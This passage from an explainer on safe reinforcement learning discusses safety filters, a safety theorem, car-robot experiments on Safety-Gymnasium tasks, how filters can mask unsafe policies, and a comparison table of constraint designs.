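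The theorem also requires every episode to start inside the safe set, rewards to be bounded, and the environment and filter to stay the same over time. Training is then always safe, and algorithms that converge in ordinary environments also converge in the filtered one, under the usual conditions such as enough exploration. If a policy is within a small margin of optimal in the filtered environment, it is within the same margin of the best safe policy when it runs with the same filter. The theorem does not cover how quickly the agent learns, and it does not apply where no action is completely safe, as on the wet floor in the earlier example.

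Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters with a car robot on two modified Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In one, the car drives to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it drives quickly around a circle inside a square wall. Their stricter filter simulates the proposed action followed by 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can reach a safe stop. A simpler filter relies on a learned estimate of whether the state is safe.

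The comparison included SAC agents without a filter, whose episodes ended at the first violation. Oh and colleagues note that ending episodes this way "implicitly encourages" safe behaviour. All methods except CPO converged within 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

- **Violations:** The strict filter allowed none in five training runs on either task. The simpler filter allowed some, but fewer than SAC or CPO had.
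- **Return:** On the goal task, the filtered agents did at least as well as SAC. On the circle task, the agent with the strict filter learned faster and finished with a clearly higher return.

The difference on the circle task is probably due to how often the agents encountered the wall. Driving fast near the wall earned high rewards but made crashes likely, so the filter kept many episodes from being cut short. SAC's lower return may therefore reflect slower learning, shorter test episodes or both. The violation counts exclude any violations during the fallback policy's training, which took two million steps.

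### What a filter hides

A filter can make an unsafe policy look safe. In the car example, suppose the filter replaces driving straight with steering. The policy then gets a value of 8 whether it proposes steering or driving straight, so training doesn't teach it to prefer steering. A policy that proposes driving straight has the same perfect record as one that proposes steering while the filter is on, but it hits the obstacle when the filter is off.

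A video released with *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* illustrates this by showing the same untrained policy with the filter off and on. Another video colours the spaceship red whenever the filter intervenes, with a deeper shade for larger corrections. The red appears less often as training continues, which is evidence that the policy is learning to avoid the walls. This learning can't be measured by counting violations, because the count stays at zero throughout.

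The theorem of Oh and colleagues guarantees safety only for the policy and filter together, so evaluators should report whether the filter was on and how often it intervened. If the filter might fail or be absent in deployment, the designer should also test the policy without it in simulation.

A filter takes the safety signal out of the reward, but a low return may still mean that the policy is weak or that the filter blocks too many safe actions. Running the same policy in simulation with a more permissive filter can help separate these explanations.

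### The designs compared

| Design | What the agent experiences after a violation | Does reward scale still matter? | What the designer needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded cuts, as in *CaT* | The episode continues, but the agent loses a share of its current and future reward | Partly. Doubling all rewards changes nothing, but adding a constant makes violations more costly | Measurable limits, a maximum cut for each limit, and non-negative rewards |
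| Budget in the state, as in Sootla and colleagues | Normal reward until the budget runs out, then the same low reward for every action | Yes, because the low reward is fixed | A cost signal, a budget and a suitable low reward |
| Safety filter, as in Oh and colleagues | A perfect filter prevents violations, so the agent experiences only the results of safe actions | Not for the safety of the filtered actions, though the policy may still propose unsafe ones | A reliable way to predict danger and a safe action to use instead |
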